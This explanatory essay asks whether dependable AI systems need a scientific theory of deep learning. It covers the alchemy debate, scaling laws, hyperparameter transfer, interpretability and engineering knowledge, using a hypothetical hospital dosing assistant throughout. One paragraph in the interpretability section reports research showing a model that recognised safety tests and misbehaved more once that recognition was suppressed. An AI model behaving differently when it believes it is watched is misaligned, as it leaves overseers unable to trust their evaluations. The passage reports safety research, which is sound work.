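# Understanding AI methods and building dependable AI systems

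## Methods and systems, science and engineering

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs get their behaviour from examples. Most of the AI now in public use, such as chatbots and translation software, uses deep learning, a family of machine-learning techniques that train large neural networks on large amounts of data. Deep learning poses a scientific problem, explaining why its methods work as well as they do, and an engineering problem, using those methods to build systems that people have good reason to rely on. Researchers have argued publicly since at least 2017 about how much the engineering depends on the science.

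### How a network gets its behaviour

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. It takes in numbers that represent, say, the pixels of an image or the words of a text, multiplies and adds them many times, and outputs numbers that represent an answer. The multipliers, called parameters, are set by a process called training. A network can have millions or even trillions of parameters, as Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical analysis of the field.

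A network with a single parameter is enough to show the procedure. Suppose that it predicts a drug dose by multiplying a patient's body weight by a parameter w. (All the figures here are illustrative.) A pharmacist gave a child of 20 kg a dose of 200 mg. With w at 8, the network predicts 160 mg, which is 40 mg too low. The training program squares this error to get the loss, a measure of how wrong the network is. It then calculates the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would change if w went up slightly. Here the slope is 2 × (160 − 200) × 20, or −1,600. The program corrects w by a simple rule:

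new w = old w − learning rate × slope

With a learning rate of 0.001, w rises to 9.6 and the next prediction is 192 mg. The error falls from 40 mg to 8 mg, and each further step cuts it to a fifth of its previous value. With a learning rate of 0.003, w rises to 12.8, the prediction overshoots to 256 mg, and each further step increases the error. For one parameter and one example, a little algebra shows that the learning rate has to stay below 0.0025 for the error to shrink.

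Training a real network follows the same rule, applied to every parameter at once and repeated over many small, randomly chosen batches of examples. This method is called stochastic gradient descent. For the large language models behind chatbots, the examples are mostly passages of text. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the model by showing it examples of instructions carried out well and rewarding it for answers that human evaluators prefer.

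Programmers write the code for the network's layout and the correction rule, but nobody writes a line that tells the model to lower a dose when a patient's kidneys are failing. If the model does so, the behavior came from adjusting its parameters to fit the examples. Symbolic AI, an older tradition, used explicit rules that a person could trace step by step. Nguyen writes that such systems were easy to interpret but performed poorly outside carefully constrained settings. Learning from data removed much of that limitation, but the resulting models lack traceable rules. When a trained model gets a dose wrong, there is usually no faulty line for a programmer to find and correct.

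### Method, model and system

Much confusion comes from using "AI" for three different things, which an invented example helps to distinguish. A hospital installs an assistant that reads patient records and proposes 1,000 drug doses a day. A pharmacist confirms or rejects each proposal before a nurse gives the drug.

The AI method behind the assistant is a general technique that combines a type of network with a procedure for training it. Researchers publish methods, and any laboratory with enough data and computing power can use them. The model is the network that one company trained on its own data using the method. In practice, it is a very large file of parameters.

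The AI system is what the hospital runs. It includes the model, the software that fetches the patient's record, the standing instructions placed before every request, a calculator and a drug database that the model can call, and the screen that shows the proposal. It also includes the pharmacist and the rule that no dose goes out unconfirmed.

One method can produce thousands of models, and one model can be used in thousands of systems. A second hospital might buy the same model but connect it to an out-of-date drug database, or give its pharmacists half as long to check each proposal. Its patients would then face a different level of risk, even though the model was identical. Nguyen makes a similar point about language models that use external tools. A model that uses a calculator for arithmetic gains the calculator's reliability, but correctness then depends on whether the model uses the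 tool properly. More of the engineering goes into deciding which component acts and when.

### Two questions

We can ask why a method works, or sometimes why a particular model does. We can also ask whether a system is reliable in a particular setting, such as a hospital with its own patients, staff and software. Nguyen distinguishes these concerns as epistemic rigor, which concerns scientific knowledge and understanding, and operational rigor, which concerns reliable performance in use.

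Either question can be answered while the other stays open. Suppose mathematicians had a complete theory of the assistant's training method that explained exactly why networks trained this way give good answers on new cases similar to their training data. The hospital then replaces its records software, and the new version stores body weight in pounds. The assistant reads the 20 kg child's weight as 44 kg and, for a drug given at 10 mg per kilogram, proposes 440 mg instead of the correct 200 mg. The theory is still correct, but the hospital could not have used it to predict this error, because the fault lies in the connection between two pieces of software. The hospital also could not use the theory to find out whether a pharmacist still looks closely at the eight-hundredth proposal of the day.

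In the opposite case, nobody can explain why the training method produces such a good model, but for a year the hospital has its pharmacists work out every dose themselves before they see the assistant's proposal. This produces 365,000 comparisons (again illustrative), sorted by drug, ward and type of patient. The hospital would then know a good deal about whether to rely on the assistant for those patients and drugs. Medicine often works this way. As Nguyen observes, it gets reliable outcomes from treatments whose mechanisms doctors only partly understand.

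A track record covers only the conditions under which the hospital collected it. The switch to pounds or a new version of the model would make last year's results an unreliable guide to this year's risk. With a good theory, the hospital might be able to tell which changes matter. That possibility is the main reason to ask whether people can rely on a system for long without understanding it. The argument that made the subject famous already suggested this possibility, though not clearly.

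### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted a prize for older work of lasting influence at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, then known as NIPS, and told the audience that machine learning had become alchemy. He did not mean that machine learning failed. In a passage quoted in Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, he points out that alchemists invented metallurgy and modern glass-making, but also believed that they could turn base metals into gold and that leeches cured diseases. According to Synced's news report *LeCun vs Rahimi*, he was concerned that machine learning had moved into healthcare and public debate. He wanted society's systems to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge, and not on alchemy".

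That remark treats the two questions as one. Rahimi starts from systems on which people rely and ends with knowledge of methods, assuming that the first needs the second. His main target was the methods. Hutson's news article for the journal *Science*, *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy*, summarised the charge that researchers do not know why some algorithms work and others don't, and have no rigorous criteria for choosing between network designs. A fuller copy of the article, Awesome Capital's *AI researchers allege that machine learning is alchemy* (2018), includes Rahimi's own distinction between a single system that is a black box and "an entire field that's become a black box". It also reports a complaint by François Chollet, another Google researcher, that people adopted pet methods for tuning the learning rate without understanding why one was better than another. Algebra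 is enough to explain this for the one-parameter network above, but Chollet's colleagues relied on folklore to tune networks with millions of parameters.

Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison with alchemy insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He agreed that understanding is good, but argued that inventing new techniques is a separate goal and that, in the history of technology, useful devices had "almost always preceded" the theory that explains them. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He suggested that this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take on a complicated one only after it becomes practically important.

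LeCun's other argument came from the history of his own field. The loss of a neural network is non-convex, meaning its graph has many separate valleys, and gradient descent may stop in a poor one. No theorem guaranteed a good result, and LeCun said this led researchers to give up neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods that had proofs, although the networks worked well in practice. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light because the light is better there.

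LeCun's historical claim needs to be checked against what engineers knew and when they knew it. Even if every example holds, the list shows only that people can build a *useful* device before they have its theory. A telescope proves useful the first time it shows the moons of Jupiter, but a dosing assistant also has to be right for the next patient. The list doesn't show how often early versions of the inventions failed or whom they hurt.

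Rahimi replied about six hours later, in a milder tone. He wrote in *Response to Yann LeCun* that "Math for math's sake won't help." He saw the problem as one of teaching. Experts such as LeCun had built good intuitions by running huge numbers of experiments, while newcomers saw whole models that worked as if by magic. He asked for simple experiments and simple theorems as small building blocks that would let experts pass on what they knew. He conceded that alchemical methods were important because they speed things up. Synced reported that LeCun accepted the point about teaching but doubted that anyone would find simple theorems specific to neural networks. He compared the problem to the motion of fluids or of three bodies under gravity, where physicists have the equations but no general formula that solves them.

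Rahimi and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, his co-author on the talk, then set out the position more carefully in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). They considered better experiments the most important part of rigor, ahead of additional theory. They wanted controlled tests like those physicists run, and thought "because it worked" should be a justification of last resort. They also corrected one of their examples, a training run that had failed because a change in rounding turned a setting of 0.999 into 1, which made the program divide by zero. They accepted that this was an ordinary software bug. In two other examples, which still stood, changing only the order in which the computer added up numbers sent gradient descent to a very different solution.

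Of the findings in this exchange, the last bears most directly on reliance. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the last digits of a sum, and a change of hardware or software can change that order. If the company behind the hospital's assistant retrained it from the same data on new machines, it might get a model that behaves differently for some patients, and the year of comparisons would apply only to the old model.

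In April 2018, Rahimi and his collaborators presented a follow-up paper that turned the complaint into recommendations. One was the ablation study, in which researchers delete the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see what each contributes. When other researchers had stripped most of the complexity from a leading translation program, it translated from English into German and French better than before, so its designers had evidently not known what the extra parts were for. Another was "sliced analysis", which breaks down an average score to see whether a gain in one area hides a loss elsewhere. A hospital would want this analysis because an update that improves doses on average could make them worse for infants. LeCun was still not persuaded, and told *Science* that the practice was engineering, which is messy. Recht thought the field needed both messy and careful work. He wanted the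 careful work for the sake of reliability, because researchers have to understand where failures come from. Understanding failures is a narrower goal than developing a theory of why deep learning succeeds, and probably a more attainable one.

### The call for an engineering discipline

LeCun used "engineering" to mean tinkering that gets results. A few months after the exchange, Michael Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at Berkeley, used the word for something he thought did not yet exist. His essay *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* appeared on Medium in 2018. AIhub's *What is AI* (2021) summarizes it as a plea to tone down the hype and develop the field as a human-centric engineering discipline. Jordan thought talk of "AI" distracted people from a wider set of problems. The Computing Community Consortium (2018) reported that these included intelligence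 augmentation (computing that extends what people can do) and intelligent infrastructure (the networks of data and devices around them). The hospital assistant belongs to both. Jordan wanted universities to bring social scientists into the work alongside experts in computing and statistics, which makes sense if the system being engineered includes the people who use it, such as the hospital's pharmacists.

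The essay prompted considerable debate. Stephen Hanson published a rebuttal, declaring in its title that the revolution had arrived and was "the real thing". When Harvard Data Science Review republished the essay on 1 July 2019, it also published eleven commentaries and a rejoinder by Jordan, according to *Michael I. Jordan*, the journal's list of his publications.

One commentator, the Harvard computer scientist Barbara Grosz (2019), credited Jordan in *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article “Artificial Intelligence”* with showing that many people had "neglected to separate foundational understanding from engineering". She most valued his call for a discipline whose systems "should be built to work as claimed". She also thought the essay left out a historical lesson and a crucial dimension of the engineering challenge.

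"Work as claimed" is a different standard from any that Rahimi or LeCun had proposed. It requires someone to state in advance what the system will do and under what conditions, and then take responsibility for whether it does. Rahimi's simple experiments might help an engineer meet that standard, but neither they nor LeCun's record of successful inventions is enough to meet it.

All these texts are at least seven years old, and the programs they discuss are far weaker than current ones. They explain where the question came from but say little about the present state of the theory. Nguyen, who writes about models that use tools and carry out long tasks on their own, still finds that testing and monitoring in AI take the place of prior understanding, whereas in aeronautics they confirm that a machine behaves as predicted by well-understood theory. He accepts that measured performance may be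 enough to keep making systems more capable, but argues that to prevent catastrophic harm from powerful ones, developers will have to understand whether a system keeps to its intended objectives outside the conditions of its training.

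## What it means to understand an AI method

Nguyen observed that testing in AI takes the place of prior understanding, which raises the question of what such understanding would consist of. The one-parameter dosing network from the previous section is small enough to give an answer. Each training step multiplies its error by the same factor:

factor = 1 − 800 × learning rate

The 800 measures how sharply the loss curves as w changes. The formula explains why the error shrinks at a learning rate of 0.001, where each step multiplies the error by 0.2. It also predicts the error after any number of steps, such as the fall from 40 mg to 8 mg and then to 1.6 mg. At learning rates above 0.0025, the formula shows that training fails because the factor falls below −1 and the error grows.

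Understanding a method scientifically means being able to explain why it works, predict what it will do in cases nobody has tried, and say where the explanation stops holding. People easily forget these limits. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) includes them in its list of seven desirable qualities of a theory, under the heading "humble". It points out that every branch of physics fails outside certain conditions, and that students learn those conditions along with the theory so that they can use it reliably.

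### Training, mechanisms and behaviour

Researchers apply this standard to three things. The first is the training process, which turns random starting parameters into a working model. With a theory of training, the hospital might be able to predict whether retraining its assistant on new machines would produce much the same model. The second is the set of mechanisms inside the trained model, such as the calculation that turns a poor kidney test result into a lower dose. The third is the model's behaviour, meaning the doses it proposes for different patients.

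Simon and colleagues compare the study of training to physics, the study of mechanisms to biology and the study of behaviour to psychology, and they expect all three to be necessary. Strictly speaking, only the training process is part of the AI method. Mechanisms and behaviour are properties of a particular model, so two models trained by the same method on different hospitals' records could differ in both.

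Developers wrote the training rule and can record every parameter, slope and loss value, so secrecy is not the obstacle at any level, at least for people who have the model. Few sciences can measure their subject so completely. But a full list of a billion parameters explains nothing by itself, and Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the number of parts and the way they interact.

### The case for a theory of training

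Fourteen researchers from universities and research institutes wrote the paper, and most of their argument concerns training. They believe that a theory is starting to emerge and propose to call it "learning mechanics", after the branch of physics that studies forces and motion. They acknowledge that developers found today's training methods largely by trial and error, and that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". More than eight years after Rahimi's speech, they still describe the training and use of large models as closer to alchemy than to science.

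Their first line of evidence is that theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. A deep linear network, for example, keeps the many layers (successive stages of calculation) of a real network but drops the steps that let it represent curved relationships. The smallest version multiplies its input by one parameter and then by another. The slope of the loss for each parameter is proportional to the other parameter, so if both start near zero, learning is very slow at first and speeds up as they grow. Learning is also faster when the pattern in the data is stronger, so a network with many such pairs picks up the strongest pattern first and weaker ones later. Saxe and colleagues worked this out in 2014, and ordinary networks often behave similarly, learning simple relationships before complicated ones.

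Theorists can also solve a network if they approximate its output as a linear function of its parameters. They can then predict its average error on new data quite accurately. But because the linear version cannot develop new internal features during training, as real networks do, it often overestimates how much data a network will need.

The second line of evidence comes from treating networks as infinitely large. Physicists derive the ideal gas law for an infinite number of particles, and it describes an ordinary container of gas well. Theorists similarly let a network's width, the number of units in each layer, grow to infinity. They found that a very wide network can learn in two different ways, depending on how strongly its output is scaled at the start of training. In the "lazy" regime, its parameters hardly change, but these tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. In the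 "rich" regime, the parameters change a lot and the network forms new features.

The same split appears in networks of ordinary size. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, a network with 200 units learns to imitate a much smaller one. With an output multiplier of 0.1, its parameters line up with those of the small network, while with a multiplier of 30, the loss still falls but the parameters barely move. Many theorists assume that practical networks roughly approximate infinite ones, but nobody has yet stated that assumption precisely or proved it.

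### Laws that nobody can derive

The third line of evidence is a set of regularities that researchers found by measurement. One concerns the dosing network's learning-rate limit of 0.0025, which is 2 divided by the curvature of 800. The curvature is constant in the dosing network but changes throughout training in a real one. When researchers train a typical network on all its examples at once, the curvature in the steepest direction rises until it reaches about 2 divided by the learning rate, where the simple formula predicts failure. The curvature then stays near that value, and training continues.

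Theorists can explain why the curvature comes back down. The parameters begin to swing back and forth, and the swings push them towards flatter regions. Predictions based on this account closely match experiments. Theorists don't yet know why the curvature climbs in the first place in realistic networks.

Scaling laws are the best-known regularity. A scaling law is an empirical formula that predicts a model's average error from its size, its data and its computing power. Some of that error will always remain, because nobody can predict every next word of a text with certainty. The rest, called the reducible error, falls roughly as a power of the resources spent:

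reducible error = constant × (computing power)^−0.05

With an exponent of −0.05, assumed here for illustration, ten times the computing power cuts the reducible error by about 11%, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. Halving the reducible error would take about a million (2^20) times the computing power. A developer can fit such a curve to a series of small models and estimate how good a much larger one will be before paying for it. Developers already use scaling laws to decide how to divide a computing budget.

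Scaling laws predict well but explain very little. Simon and colleagues report that nobody knows why the error follows a power law or what determines the exponent. Most proposed explanations are based on the structure of the data, though the network's design and the training procedure may matter too. No theory reliably predicts the exponent for realistic cases. Without an explanation, it is also hard to know how far beyond the measured range a curve will hold.

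Even with a perfect scaling law, the hospital could not predict which doses its assistant will get wrong, because the law describes average prediction error over an enormous amount of text, and drug doses are a tiny part of it. The average could fall by 11% while the assistant's doses for infants got worse.

### Tuning a small network to train a large one

The fourth line of evidence has had the clearest practical use. Before training starts, developers have to choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, the width of the network and the batch size, which is the number of examples used for each correction. They can afford to find good values by experiment for a small network, but for the largest ones each attempt could mean another very expensive training run. And the best learning rate for a small network is usually too high for a large one.

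Some settings turn out to be linked in simple ways. If developers double both the batch size and the learning rate in stochastic gradient descent, the parameters follow nearly the same path in half as many steps. For width, theorists wrote the learning rate as

learning rate = base rate × (width)^c

and asked which values of c and of similar exponents keep training sensible as the width grows towards infinity. Badly chosen exponents make training blow up or stall. Those that remain lead to one of two outcomes: the network's internal features stay frozen or they keep developing. Since most tasks require new features, this settles how the settings should scale. Suppose that c came out at −1 for a certain layer. A learning rate of 0.0032 at a width of 256 would then become 0.0002 at a width of 4,096, because the network is 16 times as wide.

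Yang and colleagues tested the idea in *Tensor Programs V* (2022) by training transformers, the type of network behind most language models, at several widths on the WikiText-2 text collection. Under the standard scheme, the best learning rate fell as the networks got wider. Under the new scheme, the best base rate stayed almost the same. A developer can therefore tune a small model and reuse the settings on a large one, which is called hyperparameter transfer. Chollet had complained that people tuned learning rates by folklore, and in this case theory replaced some of it.

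But the theory does not fully explain why the procedure works as well as it does. The mathematics describes what happens as the width approaches infinity, but not how quickly the best settings stop changing as the width grows, and a developer with a finite budget depends on that. Transfer works when both networks are "sufficiently wide", and people mostly find out how wide that is by trying. Simon and colleagues cite later work suggesting that a few summary statistics converge quickly and largely determine the best settings. If that holds up, theorists may be able to predict when transfer will fail.

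The fifth line of evidence is that networks of different designs often end up alike. In one experiment, two image generators with different architectures produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. In another, the internal representations of language models grew more similar to those of vision models as the language models improved. If so many networks converge, a theory could concentrate on what they share. However, the evidence is weaker than it first appears because researchers do not agree on how to measure the similarity of two representations, and recent work found that the apparent convergence depends heavily on the measure used.

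### Objections and replies

Simon and colleagues answer five objections to the project. One is that capable people have worked on a theory for decades without finding one, so there may be none to find. They reply that deep learning became successful only recently, which gave researchers new phenomena to measure, and that the field has since drawn in many physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists. Major sciences have also usually taken several decades to develop. These are reasons to keep trying, but they are not evidence that the attempt will succeed.

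A more specific worry is that the networks theorists can solve are far simpler than a large language model. The paper acknowledges that a theory of language models will take considerable time, and it presents "local theories" of single components as a nearer goal. Hyperparameter transfer shows that this goal is reasonable and that a local theory can save money even when nobody understands the model as a whole.

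Other critics say that a model's high-level behaviour is what matters, and that a theory of parameters is too detailed to capture it. The paper largely agrees, placing learning mechanics farthest from the study of behaviour, with research on mechanisms in between. This concession matters to anyone who relies on a model, since users only encounter its behaviour. Some critics would prefer a theory of data to a theory of networks. The paper says both are necessary, because a network learns whatever structure its data contains.

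The last objection is that AI will work out the theory before people do. The paper argues that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs will probably come from scientists working with AI rather than from AI alone, and that people need a theory they can read if they are to oversee AI systems. The second point is a forecast that could easily be wrong. The third would hold even then, because if only machines could follow the theory, people would have to trust what the machines told them about it.

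### Looking inside a trained model

Interpretability is research that explains a trained model's behaviour by what happens inside it. Mechanistic interpretability, its most detailed form, tries to reverse-engineer the calculations that the model's parameters perform. Simon and colleagues describe a recent split between an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants targeted interventions that solve particular problems.

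In late 2025 a Google DeepMind team moved away from the goal of near-complete reverse-engineering of networks, which its post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says still feels far out of reach. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, additional networks that translate a model's internal numbers into a short list of active features, ideally ones that a person can name. The researchers predicted that a classifier built on these features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but it mostly did not. They concluded that they should have tested the technique on concrete tasks much earlier, instead of measuring how accurately the features reproduced the original numbers.

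Their example of useful work came from Anthropic. When the company ran its existing tests for harmful conduct on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour was 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Interpretability researchers found a pattern in its internal numbers that went with this recognition. When they subtracted the pattern while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. This did not require a complete account of the network, and the simple subtraction worked better than more complex methods, according to a summary of a talk by the team's leader, Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

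Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, wrote that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". The DeepMind post is more careful, and neither rules out that ambitious work could succeed with more time nor asks others to stop. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post critical of the new approach, argues that if researchers judge every technique by whether it beats simpler methods on a task, the techniques that survive will be those that raise the score, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. The objection has some force, since researchers may change a model's behaviour with a subtraction without learning the reason for that behaviour. But the sparse autoencoder results show the opposite risk, that researchers spend a long time improving a measure from which they learn little.

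*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by researchers at Anthropic in July 2026, reports that a small part of a language model's internal activity carries the intermediate steps of its reasoning. The researchers found this part with a technique called the Jacobian lens. Between layers, a language model holds a long list of numbers for each token. The researchers measured how a small change to those numbers at one layer alters the model's output at that point and later in the text, then averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. Averaging removes effects specific to a single prompt and leaves a pattern for each word in the vocabulary that makes the model more likely to produce that word at some point. Applied to a new text, the lens gives a ranked list of words for every layer.

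For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider", although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To check whether this was a coincidence, the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant" and changed nothing else. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that required an unspoken intermediate step, similar swaps produced the answer that matched the new pattern in 54% of trials on the smallest of three models and 70% on the other two.

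The "spider" pattern might already contain some of the answer "8", so the researchers also swapped the patterns that represent the answers and compared the layers at which each kind of swap worked. Swaps of the intermediate word took effect at earlier layers, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has. When the researchers removed the ten strongest patterns at every position across a wide band of layers, multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero, while multiple-choice answers and judgements of whether a text was positive or negative barely changed. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, adds that the patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity.

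One example resembles the hospital assistant's work. A user says they took Tylenol, a painkiller, and their pain is gone. At that point in the message, before the model begins its reply, the lens shows "safe" and "safely" if the dose was 1,000 mg, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" if it was 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose. A hospital might be tempted to use the lens as an alarm.

Other results in the same paper are reasons not to rely on the lens. In a test of whether one swapped word would change the answers to many different questions, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Either the model handles small numbers somewhere else or the lens misrepresents them, and either would be a problem for a system that proposes doses. The lens also covers only concepts that the model's vocabulary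 expresses as a single token, and some of its lists make no sense. Above all, the researchers cannot predict whether a given task will use this part of the network, so if "WARNING" did not appear, a pharmacist could not conclude that the dose was safe.

The finding explains some of what happens in a model, and in the clearest cases it predicts the effect of an intervention more often than not, but its limits are still largely unknown. The main experiments also used Anthropic's own models. The company has released its code, and Hugging Face's explanatory post *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small example on an open model.

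### Averages and worst cases

Older theories of machine learning could prove that a simple method's error would stay below a certain limit, even in bad cases. Deep networks do far better than such proofs can guarantee or explain, so the proofs are little help in predicting how a real network will perform. Simon and colleagues therefore prefer "accurate average-case predictions" to rigorous limits on the worst case. This is sensible for a young science. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules, and a theory of training can likewise predict a model's loss without tracking individual examples.

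A hospital has to care about the error in each patient's dose as well as the average error. Suppose one assistant proposes 1,000 doses a day, each off by 2%. A second gets 999 exactly right and proposes ten times the correct dose for the remaining patient, an error of 900%. The second assistant's average error is only 0.9%, but pharmacists would rightly prefer the first, since a 2% error is harmless for most drugs and a tenfold overdose can kill. Averaging the squared errors would rank the first assistant higher, but it still would not show which patient was in danger or how large the next error could be.

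Research on mechanisms might eventually help with this. If someone found the calculation behind the tenfold error, they could look for the kinds of patients that trigger it. Simon and colleagues hope that a theory of training will strengthen such research by showing when its basic assumptions hold. In remarks quoted in a forum post, *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says he sees no realistic world in which researchers understand models well enough to give the "robust guarantees" some people want, though he thinks partial understanding has already been useful for safety.

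Whether people can depend on a system without such guarantees is a separate question. But the hospital cannot use any current theory of deep learning to calculate the largest overdose its assistant could propose. To limit the size of an overdose, the hospital would need a check outside the model, such as ordinary software that rejects any dose above a fixed number of milligrams per kilogram.

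## What engineers know and how they learn it

A hospital that wants software to block dangerous doses has to choose a limit for each drug. If the limit is too high, the software will miss overdoses, and if it is too low, pharmacists will get so many false alarms that they start to dismiss them. The people who set the limit need measured data on the drug, some idea of how pharmacists react to alarms, and experience of earlier systems that went wrong. They can't work out a good limit from a theory of neural networks.

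Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of technology, studied this kind of knowledge in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). He rejected the common view that engineering is simply applied science. He called technology "an autonomous body of knowledge", different from the science with which it interacts (quoted in Schmidt, 2008). He divided what designers know into six categories. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

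| Category | What it covers | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental design concepts | How a device works, and the layout most designers use for it | The assistant proposes a dose and a pharmacist decides |
| Criteria and specifications | General aims turned into numbers | No dose more than 10% away from the pharmacist's own figure |
| Theoretical tools | Mathematics, physical theory and useful approximations | Statistics for estimating an error rate from a sample of doses |
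| Quantitative data | Measured properties and recommended values | Safe dose ranges by age and weight |
| Practical considerations | Lessons from making, using and maintaining devices | Pharmacists check less closely late in a shift |
| Design instrumentalities | Procedures, ways of thinking and judgement | Knowing how to trace a wrong dose back to its source |

Science contributes to several of these categories, but engineers produce much of the knowledge themselves. Vincenti listed seven activities that generate engineering knowledge, and only one is transfer from science. The others are invention, theoretical engineering research, experimental engineering research, design practice, production and direct trial.

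Stacey, Eckert and colleagues (2025), in *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge*, still consider Vincenti's list the best available, but think it needs a separate category for the explicit procedures engineers learn. One example is a step-by-step way of listing how each part of a product could fail and how serious that would be. The procedures Vincenti mentions are mostly very general strategies for solving problems, whereas a company can teach explicit procedures to new staff or pass them on to another company.

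The Britannia Bridge in Wales shows how engineers can create new knowledge when they have no theory to apply. In the 1840s Robert Stephenson had to carry a railway across the Menai Strait. British engineers thought a suspension bridge would be too flexible for trains, and an arch would have blocked the masts of naval ships, so he proposed two enormous iron tubes with the trains running inside. In *What Engineers Know*, a 1997 interview in Invention & Technology, Vincenti explains that tests revealed a problem nobody had studied, the buckling of thin plates at the top of the tube, and that Stephenson and his colleagues had to find a solution by trial and error. Engineers built only a few more bridges of this type, but they used what the team had learned to design cranes, ships' hulls and eventually aircraft.

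### One arrangement that works

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, distinguishes science from engineering by the kind of claim each must support. In a passage from *Radical Abundance* (2013), quoted in Goodreads' *Radical Abundance Quotes*, he compares a universal physical theory to a claim about all possible systems, which a single counterexample can disprove, and a design to a claim that some possible system exists. Scientists therefore look for the one account that fits every case, while engineers can choose among many arrangements and need only one that works.

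This freedom reduces how much engineers have to know. Suppose some pharmacologists think a drug becomes dangerous at 30 mg per kilogram of body weight and others think it becomes dangerous at 50. They would have to find the true figure to settle their disagreement, but a hospital that normally gives 10 mg per kilogram can set its limit at 15 and be safe whichever group is right.

However, a system that works once may not be one that people can rely on. A single correct dose proves only that the assistant can produce one. The hospital needs a claim with two parts:

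there is a design such that, for every patient within the stated operating conditions, the dose stays within safe limits

The first part leaves the designer free to choose, while the second is a general claim that a single overdose would disprove. That claim is still easier to support than a law of nature, because engineers can restrict the conditions under which it has to hold. Jackson, in *Engineering and Software Engineering* (2010), gives the example of a pendulum clock, which does not have to work at sea or under water. But it does have to cope with whatever happens in its intended setting. Early pendulum clocks ran faster in winter and slower in summer. Their makers could not reasonably limit their use to one season, so they invented a pendulum that compensates for changes in temperature.

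Engineers also judge theories by how useful they are for design. Vincenti (2001), in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, describes how research engineers use experiments to find out how well a theory will serve a designer. A theory can pass that test without being strictly true, and the theoretical tools he describes include assumptions that engineers know are wrong but find useful.

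The distinction helps in judging LeCun's complaint that theorists look for their keys under the street light. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* points out that starting where the light is best makes sense if the aim is to understand the terrain. It makes less sense for someone who needs the keys.

Drexler thinks the two kinds of work also need to be organised differently. In passages that Farnam Street quotes, he writes that independent groups with diverse ideas make discoveries, but that groups working independently would never produce a passenger jet, because its parts have to fit together. The hospital's switch from kilograms to pounds is a small example of parts not fitting together, since each piece of software could be sound by itself.

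### Forty-eight propellers

Early aircraft designers had to choose propellers long before anyone had a theory good enough to calculate the best shape. A propeller blade turns as it moves forward with the aircraft, so air flows around it in a more complicated way than around a wing. William Durand and Everett Lesley of Stanford University used parameter variation. They built propellers that differed in measured ways, tested them under controlled conditions and tabulated the results. Jackson reports that they had covered 150 designs by 1926.

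Durand, in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers*, describes the first 48. The researchers started by choosing what to vary. One quantity was pitch, the distance a propeller would advance in one turn if it cut through the air like a screw through wood. They made it 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 times the diameter. They also chose two versions of each of four other features: pitch that was uniform or varied along the blade, a narrow or a wide blade, a nearly straight or a tapering outline, and a flat or a curved driving face. They then built every combination:

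3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 propellers

This gave them 24 pairs of models that differed only in blade width, so they could see whether a wider blade had the same effect at every pitch. Changing one feature at a time from a single starting design would have required only seven models, but they would not have learned how the features affect one another.

They carved the models, each three feet across, from sugar pine and ran them in a wind tunnel, mostly in air moving at about 30 or 40 miles an hour. They changed each model's speed of rotation in steps, and at every step recorded the thrust, the torque (the turning force needed to drive the propeller), and the speed and density of the air. They ran the motor with a dummy hub before and after each test to measure friction, and subtracted it from the results. They also tested whether the stream of air was wide enough. Narrowing it from five and a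 half feet to five made almost no difference, but at four feet, thrust and torque were 6 to 7% higher.

The next step was to apply the results to full-sized propellers. Durand described each operating condition by a single number:

V ÷ (N × D)

V is the forward speed, N the number of turns per second and D the diameter. For propellers of the same shape running at the same value of this number, he assumed that thrust increases with the square of the speed and the square of the diameter. Results from four propellers of the same shape, from 30 to 48 inches across, fitted this rule closely.

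Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that a three-foot model turns 25 times a second in air moving at 45 feet per second and produces 5 pounds of thrust. Its number is 45 ÷ (25 × 3), or 0.6. A nine-foot propeller of the same shape, turning at the same rate, reaches 0.6 at 135 feet per second. Its airspeed and diameter are both three times the model's, so its thrust is 3² × 3² = 81 times the model's, or 405 pounds.

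A designer who knew an aircraft's speed and how fast its engine turned could calculate this number, look up how each shape performed and choose the best. If the ideal pitch lay between two that Durand had tested, the designer could estimate its performance from the results for those two. The designer could do all this without an explanation of how the air produced the thrust.

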